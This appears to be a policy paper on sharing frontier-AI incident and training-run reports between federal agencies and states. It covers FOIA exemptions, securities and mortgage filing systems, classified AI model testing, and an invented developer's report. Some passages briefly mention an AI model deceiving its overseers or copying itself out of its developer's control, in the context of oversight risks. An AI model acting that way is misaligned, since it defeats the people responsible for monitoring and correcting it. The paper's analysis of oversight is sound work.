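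Another House bill, the U.S. Congress' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), or H.R. 9914, may borrow from the 2015 act. Representative Latta introduced it on July 23, 2026, the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, and both are cosponsors. The official record links the bill to FOIA and to the definitions section of the 2015 act. Those links would fit a bill that protects companies, perhaps including AI developers, when they warn each other about attacks. The record does not show that the bill covers AI or overrides state records laws. If it protected only voluntary warnings, it would not protect the compulsory incident reports in H.R. 9925.

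### The case against secrecy clauses

Critics of these clauses have feared from the start that a company could volunteer a damaging document to Homeland Security and thereby make it harder for neighbors to learn of a danger or sue over it. Senator Patrick Leahy called the 2002 act the most severe weakening of FOIA since Congress passed that law.

The act protects only what the company submitted. A court can still order the company to produce its original records, and a state can still gather the same facts through its own inspections. The government can also warn the public about a threat without revealing the source of its information. These safeguards are reasonable for a leaking chemical tank but less convincing for AI, because outsiders who have no sign of an incident won't know which records to demand.

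Critics can also cite the Santa Clara case as an example of how officials can misuse a secrecy label. The trial judge thought the county had "belatedly focused" on the water lines to get federal protection for an entire map, most of which did not concern infrastructure. The judge asked why the assessed value of a house in San Jose should be secret. Homeland Security had validated the map anyway, so a federal check on the label is only a modest safeguard.

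Removing companies' names from published reports would protect their identities less for AI than for cyberattacks. CIRCIA requires CISA to conceal the victim's identity when it shares information with infrastructure owners or the public. CISA estimated in its proposed rule that the law would cover more than 300,000 organizations, so an unnamed water company would be hard to identify. There are few frontier developers, so if a notice said that one of them had lost a model's weights, journalists would have only a few companies to check.

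None of the three statutes sets a date after which a report becomes public. An AI clause could keep security measures and unrepaired flaws secret for as long as disclosing them would be dangerous, but let a state announce the date and general nature of an incident once the developer had fixed the problem. Developers would object that even this announcement could embarrass them, but embarrassment is a much weaker reason for secrecy than the risk of helping a thief. The clause should also let state officials brief legislators in private without the developer's consent, since legislators may have to decide whether to change the law long before a full account can safely be published.

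## Securities and mortgage licensing: one filing that federal and state regulators read

Financial regulators already run single-filing systems. An investment adviser completes one electronic form that both the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the states read. Mortgage lenders apply for state licenses through a different system, and a federal statute preserves the confidentiality of their records when regulators share them. The adviser system is the better model for getting AI reports to states, and the mortgage statute for protecting those reports. But a state AI office would not have thousands of firms of its own to supervise, as state financial regulators do.

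### What states kept after 1996

States used to review many of the securities companies sold to the public, and some could refuse an offering they thought unfair to investors. The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 ended this for "covered securities," which include shares listed on a national exchange and mutual fund shares. A state can no longer make a company register these securities, or block their sale because it considers them a bad investment.

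Under 15 U.S.C. 77r(c), a state that has lost the power to judge a securities offering can still investigate and prosecute fraud. For most covered securities, it can also require copies of documents the company has filed with the SEC, "solely for notice purposes and the assessment of any fee." If the company doesn't file or pay, the state can suspend sales of the security within its borders. H.R. 9925's preemption clause would probably not leave states even the power to require copies.

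Congress also protected the states' fee income. Existing fees stayed in force until a state changed them, and for three years a state could demand full registration from a company that refused to pay. This probably made it easier for states to accept losing their power of review.

The act doesn't let states require filings or fees for shares listed on an exchange. State officials read the largest companies' filings in the SEC's public database. They could not get full AI incident reports this way, because nobody plans to publish those reports in full.

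### How Form ADV reaches the states

The 1996 act also divided responsibility for investment advisers, the firms that manage people's savings or advise them on investing. Advisers with at least $100 million under management now generally register with the SEC, and smaller ones register with states. A state can't require an SEC-registered adviser to register with it, but section 307 of the act lets the state require copies of the adviser's federal filings and charge a fee.

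Both groups of advisers use Form ADV, which covers a firm's ownership, clients, fees and disciplinary history. Suppose a firm in Boston manages $300 million for clients in Massachusetts and Florida. It completes the form online in the Investment Adviser Registration Depository (IARD) and selects the two states that should receive notice. It pays a $225 system fee, plus whatever each state charges. The SEC and both states can then read the same form, and they receive the firm's yearly update in the same way.

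If the firm shrank enough to leave the SEC's jurisdiction, it would register with Massachusetts on the same form. Using a common form has made it easier to move firms between regulators. Congress raised the threshold for SEC registration in 2010, and advisers managing $25 million to $100 million had to move from the SEC to the states by mid-2012, as the SEC's *Electronic Filing for Investment Advisers on IARD* explains. A common form for AI reports would similarly ease the transition if Congress later lowered the computation threshold or changed which agency received the reports.

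FINRA, the private organization that oversees stockbrokers, built and operates IARD. FINRA's *Investment Adviser Registration Depository* names the SEC and NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, as the system's sponsors. FINRA does not regulate the advisers. The SEC's *Designation of NASD Regulation, Inc. To Establish and Maintain the Investment Adviser* (2000), the order that gave the job to FINRA's predecessor, limited the operator to administrative tasks.

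Filers pay for the system. At first, an adviser with more than $100 million under management paid $1,100 to join and $550 a year. These fees were much too high, and by June 2005 they had produced a surplus of about $8.5 million, according to the SEC's *Approval of Investment Adviser Registration Depository Filing Fees* (2005). The SEC waived a year of annual fees. Today no adviser pays the system more than $225 a year.

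ThinkAdvisor's *Number of RIAs Sets New Record* (2026) counted 16,544 SEC-registered advisers and 15,799 state-registered ones in 2025. The SEC-registered advisers managed $176.8 trillion and the state-registered ones $411.9 billion, so the states supervise nearly half of the firms but about a quarter of one percent of the money.

States also receive many notices about the bigger firms. At the end of 2024, 13,496 SEC-registered advisers had 118,209 notice filings in effect, or nearly nine each, according to NASAA (2025). Texas had 8,016 of these filings, although only 1,031 of the firms were based there.

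### What a state can do with the form

A state that receives a notice filing can't reject it, but it can license the adviser's representatives who work in the state and sue the adviser for fraud or deceit. For example, Florida could sue the Boston firm if its regulator found that the firm had lied to clients about how much money it manages, but it would have to leave a poor compliance manual to the SEC.

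State regulators use their powers often. *SEC and state regulators tighten grip on fraud in fiscal 2026* (Randall, 2026) reports that they had more than 9,000 active investigations in 2025 and brought 1,036 enforcement actions. The SEC brought 348 in its 2026 fiscal year. These totals cover all kinds of securities cases and don't show how many began with something an official noticed in a filing. They also count a small state case against one salesman the same as a national fraud case. Still, state regulators clearly have investigators and lawyers who can act on a suspicious filing.

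Failure to register was the most common reason for state enforcement actions involving advisers in 2024, according to NASAA. A public register helps catch this because a client or examiner can look up a firm and see that it isn't listed. For AI, the lists of large developers that New York and Illinois must publish could serve the same purpose, even if the incident reports stayed secret. If Congress ended the state filings, it could require Commerce to publish such a list.

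### Why the adviser system proves little about secrecy

The SEC publishes almost all of Form ADV on a free website, withholding only Social Security numbers, certain home addresses and details of contact employees. A state office can do little harm by leaking a document that anyone can download, so IARD's long record is weak evidence that fifty states could protect a report on the security of model weights.

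The SEC warns advisers to enter personal information only in the fields designed for it, because the system can't recognize a Social Security number typed into a general comment box. An AI incident report would consist mostly of general comments. An agency that wanted to publish part of each report automatically would need separate boxes for the public and secret parts, and probably someone to check that the developer had used them correctly.

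Many of the same firms also file Form PF, a confidential report in which advisers to hedge funds and other private funds tell the SEC about their funds' borrowing and trading positions. The reports help federal officials look for risks to the financial system. The U.S. Code's *Reports by investment advisers* exempts them from FOIA and protects the SEC from being forced to disclose them, with exceptions for Congress, other federal agencies, self-regulatory organizations such as FINRA, and some court orders, but not for states. Recipients must keep the reports confidential.

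When Congress created this reporting duty in 2010, states had been receiving Form ADV electronically for about nine years. Congress could have given them Form PF as well, under the same confidentiality duty it placed on other recipients. It may have left states out because the form is meant to monitor the national financial system, which is a federal job. Supporters of state access to AI reports will probably face a similar argument about training-run reports.

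The SEC could probably still show a state a Form PF report, because the clause prevents others from compelling disclosure but does not forbid the SEC to share voluntarily. The U.S. Code's *Public availability of information* lets the agency give its records to people who show that they need them and provide suitable assurances of confidentiality. This is better for states than the merger law, which two appeals courts found barred federal officials from sharing at all. But the SEC decides whether to share, and a state that doesn't know what a report contains would struggle to show that it needs it.

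A state might instead ask the adviser for a copy. Section 307 preserves the states' power to require "any documents filed with the Commission" under the securities laws, and Form PF seems to fit that description. The state's own public-records law would then determine whether the copy stayed confidential, because the federal clause protects only reports that the SEC shares.

### The mortgage clause

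The SAFE Act of 2008 requires people who arrange home loans to have a state license or a federal registration. Records of both go into one system, which the act calls the Nationwide Mortgage Licensing System and Registry. State regulators now call it the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS), because they also use it to license other businesses, such as money transmitters.

The states run NMLS themselves, through a subsidiary of their association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors. A lender that wants to work in ten states enters its information once and applies to all ten, and each state makes its own decision. NMLS is therefore a single filing in a looser sense than IARD, where states receive notices that don't require a decision.

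Some of the information in NMLS is much more sensitive than the information in Form ADV. An applicant may have to supply financial records, and the states can obtain criminal histories from the FBI through the association. Regulators needed a way to share this material without giving up the right to protect it.

The solution is 12 U.S.C. 5111, the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information*. Suppose a lender submits business records through NMLS that California law requires officials to keep confidential, and a regulator in Ohio reads them:

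- California's confidentiality requirement still applies after the records enter the system, as does any legal privilege.
- Regulators can share the records with federal and state officials who oversee mortgages or other financial services, without losing that protection.
- Nobody can obtain the records under FOIA or a state public-records law. If Ohio's law gives them less protection than California's, Ohio's law yields. If it gives them more, it stands.
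- A private plaintiff can't subpoena the records or use them as evidence, though the lender can waive some of this protection.

If these rules applied to AI reports, sharing a report with a state would not waive its exemption from disclosure, and requesters could not get the report through a state with a weak public records law. Unlike the use limits in the cyber statutes, the clause does not stop a regulator from using what it reads to regulate the company.

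Some information stays public, including a loan originator's employment history and any disciplinary actions that a regulator has publicly decided. An AI statute could make a similar exception for final penalties against a developer, so the public could learn that it had filed a false report without seeing the report.

Section 5112 of the act also protects officials and the system's operator from being sued for damages over information about certain licensees that they collected or shared in good faith. By contrast, the Defense Production Act's criminal penalty would discourage a Commerce employee from sending a state an AI report collected under that act.

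States have adopted the same rule in their own statutes. Delaware's version, published by FindLaw, closely follows the federal one and overrides conflicting Delaware laws. If a court held that Congress could not displace a state's records law, the copies Delaware holds would still be protected. Congress could encourage states to pass matching statutes for AI by offering the most sensitive reports only to states that had done so.

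### What the clause would not do for AI

The mortgage clause only preserves confidentiality that another law already requires. This works for lenders, whose records are often subject to other secrecy laws. It would work less well for incident reports under H.R. 9925, which has no full secrecy clause for them. A court would have to decide whether the bill's need-to-know rule counts as a confidentiality requirement, and FOIA's Exemption 4 probably does not count as one. Congress would need to declare the reports confidential and add the mortgage clause's rules on sharing.

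The list of recipients would also need changing. The original clause covered only officials who oversee mortgages, and Congress had to amend it in December 2015 to include other financial regulators. It still doesn't mention police or emergency managers. For an AI version, naming the offices would be safer than referring to officials with "AI oversight authority", because there might be hardly any such officials if Congress had preempted most state AI regulation.

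New York might be able to use the existing mortgage clause without waiting for Congress. Its AI office, DIGIT, is part of the state's financial regulator, and Narayan has proposed that it share AI reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The clause covers "any information or material" provided to NMLS, with no requirement that it concern mortgages. If New York uploaded a developer's incident report to NMLS, it could argue that financial regulators in other states could read the report and that those states' public records laws could not force its release. A judge might well refuse to apply a mortgage statute that broadly. New York would also have to show that its law *requires* confidentiality for the report, rather than just exempting it from disclosure.

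A legal clause also can't prevent hacking. A central system reduces the number of copies, but one stolen password could give a thief every report in it. NMLS has to be open to regulators across the country and to many applicants, whereas a system for AI reports could be far more restrictive because only a handful of people in each state would need access.

### With a dozen developers

If every SEC-registered adviser paid the highest annual fee, IARD would collect about $3.7 million a year from them. A system that cost as much and served twelve AI developers would have to charge each about $310,000 a year. OpenAI could easily afford this, but twelve companies would not need so large a system. They could file through a secure website maintained by a small team.

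The fees would matter more to the states. In Texas, a charge of $100 per notice would raise about $800,000 a year at the current number of adviser filings, enough to pay several examiners, but only $1,200 from twelve developers. States would have to use general tax revenue or charge developers much more. If every state ran an AI program that cost as little as Colorado's merger-notice program did in its first year and billed the developers for it, each developer would owe about $284,000 a year across all states. That is trivial for a large developer but might be a burden for a start-up that had just trained its first frontier model.

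Expertise would be harder to replace than money. State securities examiners learn to read Form ADV by supervising thousands of small advisers, and can apply that knowledge to the notices from large ones. NASAA also trains them, and more than 400 people attended its three-day course in June 2025. An AI official in a state with no developers might see only a few incident reports a year, and perhaps none that concerned the state. Under H.R. 9925, that official could not gain experience by regulating smaller developers.

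Officials also couldn't rely much on comparing reports. An SEC-registered adviser gives more than 1,000 pieces of information on average, and a regulator with 16,544 such forms can look for firms with unusual answers. Twelve developers are too few for that, and they may describe their security in quite different ways, so someone with technical knowledge would have to read each report closely.

A standard form would still help. California, New York and Illinois already ask for nearly the same four facts about an incident, so a federal form could include those and add a technical section. Having few filers also has an advantage, because officials can call a company about an unclear answer, which a regulator could not do for every odd entry from thousands of advisers.

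States could solve the staffing problem by sharing a team, much as they share NMLS. Five specialists working for an association of states could read every federal report and explain it to the affected states, at far lower cost than fifty separate offices. H.R. 9925 would not allow this as written because it offers reports only to attorneys general, but several attorneys general might be able to hire the same specialists. Congress could also let Commerce train state officials, as the SEC already can under the U.S. Code when a state securities regulator asks for help.

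## Classified findings: election warnings in 2016 and AI model tests in 2026

Classification limits who may read a document, so it can defeat a sharing program that Congress has otherwise designed well. In 2016, federal agencies noticed Russian hackers probing state election systems. Few state election officials had clearance to read the intelligence, and the unclassified warnings they received were too vague to alarm them. The Department of Homeland Security didn't tell every state whether it had been a target until September 2017. The federal government now tests AI models through a classified process, and states have no right to see the results.

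### What the government can classify

The basic rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An authorized official may classify information only if it meets three conditions:

- The federal government owns it, produced it, controls it, or had someone produce it.
- It concerns one of eight subjects, which include intelligence methods, cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, and technology that bears on national security.
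- The official can describe how its release would damage national security.

Information is classified as Confidential if its release is expected to cause damage, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave.

A company's report doesn't become classified just because the company files it. Suppose a developer tells Commerce that intruders have copied a model's weights. The developer wrote the report from its own records, and the order doesn't stop it from showing those records to a state. But if the National Security Agency (NSA) compares the report with intercepted messages and concludes that a foreign intelligence service was responsible, it can classify that conclusion. If an official adds the classified conclusion to the company's report, the combined document is classified too, and Commerce can't send it to a state office that lacks clearance.

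The boundary is less clear for the government's own copy of a filing, which an agency might argue is under its control. Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something new that would damage national security. For example, a federal list of every large cluster in the country might be Secret even if each company's compute report was unclassified.

Some of the order's rules help with sharing. Agencies must mark which passages of a document are classified and, where practical, put the classified material in a separate annex or write an unclassified version. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, though an outsider who can't read the document will have trouble proving that they did.

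FOIA's Exemption 1 protects a record only if an agency has properly classified it under the order. A judge can read the record privately to check, but courts usually defer to an agency's sworn explanation of the harm disclosure would cause. Exemption 1 is therefore harder for a requester to defeat than Exemption 4. It also isn't limited to commercial information, so it could cover a federal finding that a model had deceived its overseers.

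### Which state officials can read it

A person normally needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need to know," meaning that their work requires the information, to read classified material. The White House's *Executive Order 13549* (2010) set up a program to apply these rules to state, local and tribal officials and to private companies. Their access normally stops at the Secret level, although agencies can make exceptions case by case, according to Courthouse News. The federal government generally keeps the documents. This protects them from state public-records laws, because a state official who has only read a document has no copy for a journalist to request.

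Special rules let a governor who signs a nondisclosure agreement get access to classified information without a background investigation, unless the official granting access finds disqualifying conduct, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Order on State, Local Access to Classified Info*. The governor can't delegate this access.

The rule fits H.R. 9925 badly because the bill offers reports to attorneys general, whom the order doesn't exempt from the investigation. If a federal agency classified its analysis of a theft in Ohio, the governor might be able to read it within days but couldn't show it to the attorney general, who has the power to sue. Even with clearance, the attorney general couldn't file it in an ordinary public lawsuit.

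In an emergency, Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head disclose classified information to people without clearances when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must disclose as little as possible, and the information stays classified. The exception would probably let federal officials warn a police chief about a model helping someone prepare an attack. It would be harder to use for a slow theft of model weights that posed no immediate threat to anyone.

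### What states learned in 2016

In the summer of 2016, Russian hackers broke into Illinois's voter registration database. They accessed up to 200,000 records, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019). The state noticed the breach in July and took the system offline.

In a conference call on August 15, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson offered help to state election officials. The department knew of no specific or credible threat to election systems, according to its account of the call. Three days later, the FBI sent state technical staff an unclassified alert with internet addresses from the Illinois attack, without blaming Russia. Homeland Security and a group that shares cyber warnings among states then asked states to search their computer logs for those addresses. The replies and data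 from network sensors turned up 20 more states, bringing the total to 21.

On October 7, Homeland Security and the director of national intelligence gave the public its first official hint, announcing that some states had seen probing of their systems, mostly from servers belonging to a Russian company. They said they could not yet attribute the probing to the Russian government.

Jeanette Manfra, a Homeland Security official, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in June 2017 that hackers had targeted systems in 21 states, but she declined to name the states. The department had notified the owners of the affected systems. But an owner might be a contractor or another state agency, so the official in charge of a state's elections might not have been told. The department called election officials in every state on September 22, 2017, 13 months after the FBI's alert and more than ten months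 after the election. Within a week, California and Wisconsin complained that the hackers had scanned other agencies' networks, not their election systems.

The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the 2016 alerts contained too little information and often went to the wrong people. A technician who received an alert could block the addresses it listed but had no reason to treat it as more serious than other alerts. Fox News' *Bipartisan agreement in Washington to thwart any 2020 election interference* reported that the alerts "blended in with previous general warnings" that states had received.

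Classification helps explain why the alerts left out the evidence about Russia, which would have made them alarming. But the department also told the owners of computer systems instead of the officials who ran elections, and it took another ten months to correct this. That happened mainly because of a separate policy, which treated a hacked organization as a victim entitled to confidentiality. Even a secretary of state with a Top Secret clearance could have missed the warning if the department had sent it to a contractor.

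Federal officials also knew less than the later figure of 21 states suggests. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, told the committee he had concluded by late August 2016 that the Russians had tried to get into systems in all 50 states. The 21 were the states where someone had found traces. If the department had waited for proof before warning a state, it would have missed many of the likely targets.

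The vague warnings still did some good. By Election Day, 33 states and 36 cities and counties had accepted Homeland Security's offer to check their systems for weaknesses. The committee found no evidence that anyone had changed a vote, but this isn't strong evidence that the warnings worked, because the hackers may never have tried to change one.

### Clearances and faster declassification

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Targeting of Election Infrastructure During the 2016 Election* (2018), an early summary of its findings, recommended faster clearances for state officials and quicker declassification of warnings. Homeland Security had offered to sponsor clearances for up to three people in each state, or about 150 in all. In March 2018, less than eight months before the midterm elections, Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen testified that only about 20 of them had full clearances.

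While the lengthy investigations continued, the government also held one-day briefings, for which officials got temporary permission to hear classified information. Intelligence agencies, the FBI and Homeland Security held them for state election officials in February 2018. Such a briefing can explain a general threat, but it is a poor way to warn about a particular attack, because someone first has to arrange it and bring the officials to a secure room.

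An official who has been briefed may also be unable to use what they learn. In May 2019, Governor Ron DeSantis announced that Russian hackers had got into the networks of two Florida counties before the 2016 election. DeSantis had signed a nondisclosure agreement and wouldn't name the counties. Floridians therefore learned of the breaches about two and a half years after they happened, but not whether their own records were involved.

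The most useful reforms seem to have been the ones that avoided classified information. In January 2020, the FBI announced that when hackers broke into a local election system, it would tell the state's chief election official as well as the local victim. State and local offices also joined a new center for sharing election warnings, which included all fifty states by the 2018 midterms. The federal government stopped paying for the center in 2025.

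In October 2020, voters in several states received threatening emails that claimed to be from the Proud Boys, a far-right group. The next evening, the director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI publicly blamed Iran. Federal agencies published technical advice within ten days. This was much faster than the federal response in 2016 and 2017, which took 13 months.

The comparison makes the reforms look a little better than they were, because the emails were already public and officials wanted to discredit them quickly, while the probing in 2016 was hidden. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's vice chairman, called elections "far more secure today than they were in 2016" (Office of Senator Warner, 2019). He gave the committee's work much of the credit, so his assessment isn't independent. But a clearance program that had reached 13 percent of its intended members can't explain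 much of the improvement by itself.

### The 2026 framework for testing AI models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created the federal system for testing frontier models' cyber abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register, told several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" within 60 days. The NSA director uses this process to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model." The government can share its assessments with AI developers and researchers, but the order doesn't mention sharing them with states.

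The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing covered models. Under it, a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "trusted partners," selected companies and other organizations that get it early so they can strengthen their defenses. The order says it does not authorize a licensing requirement, but the government had other means of stopping a model. On June 12, ten days after the order, it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend worldwide access to two models on 90 minutes' notice. It lifted the controls on June 30.

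The order gives states a small role as users of AI. Homeland Security must help them get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear who will pay for this. A state might use a model to find flaws in its own computers without seeing the federal assessment of what the model could do to them.

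The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. An unnamed official suggested that it was unclassified but that the White House had no plans to "broadcast" it. According to press accounts collected in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the framework leaves out open-source models, keeps a model under review in a high-security environment, and logs everyone who gains access.

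Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework under FOIA on August 7 and sued on September 1. The first batch of records came to 132 pages, almost entirely redacted, as Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described. On October 30, the government said it would withhold all of another 30 records, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them:

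- The framework itself is seven pages long. The government cites Exemption 1, Exemption 3 and Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations and legal advice.
- A seven-page draft executive order discusses legal authority. The government cites Exemption 5.
- Another 28 records, totaling 46 pages, tell AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a model. The government cites Exemptions 1, 3 and 4.

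The government is asserting that at least some of the framework is classified by citing Exemption 1 for it. That is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency classify a document after someone requests it, but only one document at a time and under a senior official's direction. If that happened here, the government should be able to show a judge who made the decision and when.

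The other exemptions look like weaker grounds for withholding the framework. The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the 2015 cyber information-sharing act, but rules for submitting a model to a federal review are not obviously technical data about an attack. Exemption 5's protection for deliberations normally doesn't cover a final policy, although the government also invokes the presidential communications privilege. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

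In its letter, the government warned of "grave damage to national security." That wording is closest to the order's test for Top Secret, which is above the normal limit for state officials. If the seven-page framework is Top Secret, a state official with a Secret clearance would need a special exception to read it.

The records about trusted partners show how a company's information can become part of a classified federal document. The government says it derived the names in them from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. The companies can presumably still share those lists with anyone, but the government would not tell a state, if asked, which hospitals or utilities within its borders had early access to a model.

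California state senator Josh Becker told the court how the secrecy affects legislation. In *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (Becker, 2026), he described a bill to let the state designate private organizations to verify AI systems' safety. The bill might cover some of the same risks as the federal framework, including cyberattacks and models copying themselves out of a company's control. But no member of the legislature could read the framework, and Becker wrote that legislators therefore could not harmonize state legislation with it.

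Becker supports the bill and wanted the records released, but the argument is sound even for someone who opposes both. It also applies to SB 53's equivalence clause, because California's Office of Emergency Services has to read federal guidance to judge whether it is equivalent to state law. The rules for a single filing would therefore have to be public, even if the reports stayed secret.

### The December cryptography findings

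On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first. The companies named no algorithms and kept their methods secret, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

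The companies made the discoveries and chose to withhold them. Nothing they announced suggests that classification keeps the methods secret. The NSA could classify its own assessment of which government systems the discoveries endanger, because Executive Order 13526 includes cryptology among the subjects that may be classified.

States have reason to care because they use cryptography to protect tax returns, benefit payments and driver records. A state's technology office needs to know which systems to replace first and how soon, but it doesn't need the mathematics. Three days before the companies' announcement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the post-quantum standards. A state could follow that advice without knowing what prompted it.

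But the advice would be more useful if it named the weak algorithms. Without the names, a state with a limited budget might spend a year replacing systems that were never in danger. Naming them publicly would show hostile intelligence services where to look, and even a public list of systems to replace first might reveal which algorithms are weak. The best compromise is probably to tell one or two cleared officials in each state, who could set their state's priorities without explaining them to everybody. They would need their clearances before the weaknesses were discovered, since a background investigation that began afterward might take months.

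### What could reach a state unclassified

Most of what a state needs from an AI report is probably unclassified, or would be if federal officials wrote it up separately from their own analysis.

| Information | Likely status | What a state could receive |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's account of an incident | Unclassified, but commercially sensitive | The report, under a secrecy clause |
| Who was responsible and how the government knows | Often classified | A warning with the method of attack, addresses to block and repairs to make |
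| A developer's own test results | Unclassified, but possibly dangerous | A summary, with details for approved readers |
| Federal results on a model's cyber abilities | Probably classified | A notice of the kinds of systems at risk and when to expect the model's release |
| A national list of computing clusters | Possibly classified as a collection | The entries for that state |

H.R. 9925's opt-in covers only the first and, through the verifiers' assessments, some of the third. It does not cover federal analysts' conclusions from those reports. After a theft of model weights, a state could therefore receive the company's description of the break-in but never learn that the same group had attacked two other developers that month.

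Congress could require the agency, whenever it classified a finding about an incident, to send affected states an unclassified warning within a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours. The warning should go to both the owner of the affected computers and a named official responsible for responding. The agency could also include unclassified infrastructure data that has federal protection.

A deadline alone might produce more alerts like those of August 2016, which technicians received promptly but had little reason to take seriously. The government should at least state in the warning how confident it is and whether the danger is worse than usual. "A capable foreign group is targeting AI data centers in your state" would alarm a governor without revealing whose messages the NSA had read, though in some cases even that sentence would reveal to the group that someone had noticed it.

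A few state officials with security clearances could compare the unclassified version of a warning with the original and object if it left out something that states needed and could safely have. A panel of ten, drawn from different states, would require far fewer clearance investigations than the 150 that Homeland Security attempted after 2016. It would also give state officials some influence over the wording before a warning went out.

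## One training-run report under the alternative sharing rules

The same report can be secret in one state office and open to any journalist in another, depending on the rule that governed its sharing. This section applies six sharing rules to one invented training-run report to show how they differ. No state office needs the whole report, and a short notice or summary would be enough for most of them. A single filing would save developers only a modest amount of work, and giving copies to many states would create more places from which the report could be stolen.

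### The invented report

Larkspur, the developer in this example, does not exist, and neither does its report. The company has its headquarters in San Francisco, trains its models at a data center outside Peoria, Illinois, and has many customers in New York, so all three states with frontier AI laws have some reason to read about it. The report has five parts:

- Computation: Larkspur used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its newest model.
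- Cluster site and power: the cluster near Peoria has 200,000 chips and draws 300 megawatts. Larkspur gives the building's address.
- Weight security: Larkspur lists who can copy the model's weights, and admits that its alarm for large outgoing transfers will not cover one storage system until March.
- Misuse tests: the model gave biology students significant help with two steps in growing a dangerous virus. It also found 11 flaws in software that controls water pumps. Larkspur writes that it has told the software's maker about all 11.
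- Federal assessment: analysts at the National Security Agency conclude, partly from intercepted messages, that a foreign intelligence service is trying to get into Larkspur's network. They have classified this part Secret.

Larkspur writes the first four parts, and the government adds the fifth to its own copy. Until March, the admission about the alarm is probably more useful to a thief than the rest of the report.

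Redacting one part of the report doesn't always hide it, because readers can sometimes work it out from the rest. A state that withheld the amount of computation but released the power figure and the dates would protect very little. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 300 megawatts is enough for 200,000 chips. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second for 43 days, the total is about 3 × 10^26 operations.

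### What happens under each rule

No state now requires a report like Larkspur's, and H.R. 9925 would not require one either. The table therefore applies each rule to a kind of document it was not written for, on the assumption that the rule would protect Larkspur's report as fully as the documents it does cover.

| Rule | A journalist asks a state for the report | A thief breaks into a state office | A state wants to sue over a false statement |
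|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filings, as under the three state laws | The state refuses, relying on an exemption in its reporting law | The thief gets Larkspur's four parts and has three offices to choose from | It can sue under its own law and show a judge the report |
| Federal filing with no copy, as California and Illinois allow | The state has nothing to release | The thief finds nothing | It may have a right to sue but will probably never learn of the statement |
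| Federal filing with a copy, as New York requires | The state refuses, relying on the same exemption as for its own filings | The thief gets the four parts from any state that requires copies | It can sue under its own law, using its copy |
| Opt-in without a secrecy clause, as for incident reports in H.R. 9925 | The answer depends on the state's general exemptions | The thief gets the four parts and may have 50 offices to choose from | It can sue under federal law, unless the US attorney general sues first |
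| Sharing by agreement, as for chemical secrets and tax returns | The state refuses, because federal law forbids its staff to disclose the report | The thief gets whatever the approved offices hold, and the state must report the loss | It can use the report only for the purposes Congress listed |
| A clause that overrides state records laws and limits use, as for cyberattack reports | The state refuses, whatever its own records law requires | The thief gets whatever Congress let the state receive | It needs other evidence, because a judge can't see the report |

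The federal assessment stays in Washington under all six rules, because sharing classified findings depends on clearances rather than on any of these arrangements.

The journalist has the best chance of obtaining the information under the opt-in, since only one of the attorneys general has to lack a suitable exemption. Some of the report's four parts would also be better protected than others. New York could probably withhold the chip count as business information, and perhaps the biology tests under a separate exemption for records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. Another state might have an exemption for the chip count but none that clearly covers the biology tests.

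None of the rules prevents a theft, but they do affect what happens afterwards. A state with an agreement like those for chemical secrets would have to report the loss promptly. The federal agency could then warn Larkspur that somebody had read about its alarm, and the company could repair it early. H.R. 9925 has no similar requirement for an attorney general who opts in. A secrecy clause doesn't help much here because a thief would not obey it.

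For the lawsuit, suppose Larkspur actually told the software's maker about only seven of the 11 flaws. Illinois learns this from the maker and wants to sue. If the state has no copy of the report, it doesn't know that Larkspur claimed otherwise. Under a clause like the one for cyberattack reports, the state could know about the false claim but couldn't show it to a judge. Illinois could subpoena Larkspur's emails with the maker, but the emails would show only that the company kept quiet about four flaws, not that it lied to the government.

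The opt-in helps this suit less than it appears to. The House text of H.R. 9925 expressly penalizes false statements in the transparency reports that developers publish with a new model, their registration statements, and the reports they file after a verifier's assessment, but not in incident reports or quarterly summaries. A state could argue that a false summary is not the summary the bill requires, and a court might agree. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but only federal prosecutors can bring that charge.

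### Counting the filings

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to file quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, for a total of 12 a year. If Congress added a quarterly federal summary and left the state laws alone, the total would rise to 16. If the federal summary replaced the state ones, the total would fall to four.

The states' equivalence clauses would not bring the number down that far, because only Illinois's could cover the summaries.

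| Arrangement | Summaries a developer sends each year | Copies in government hands | Offices holding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states, no federal filing | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Three states and a federal agency | 16 | 16 | 4 |
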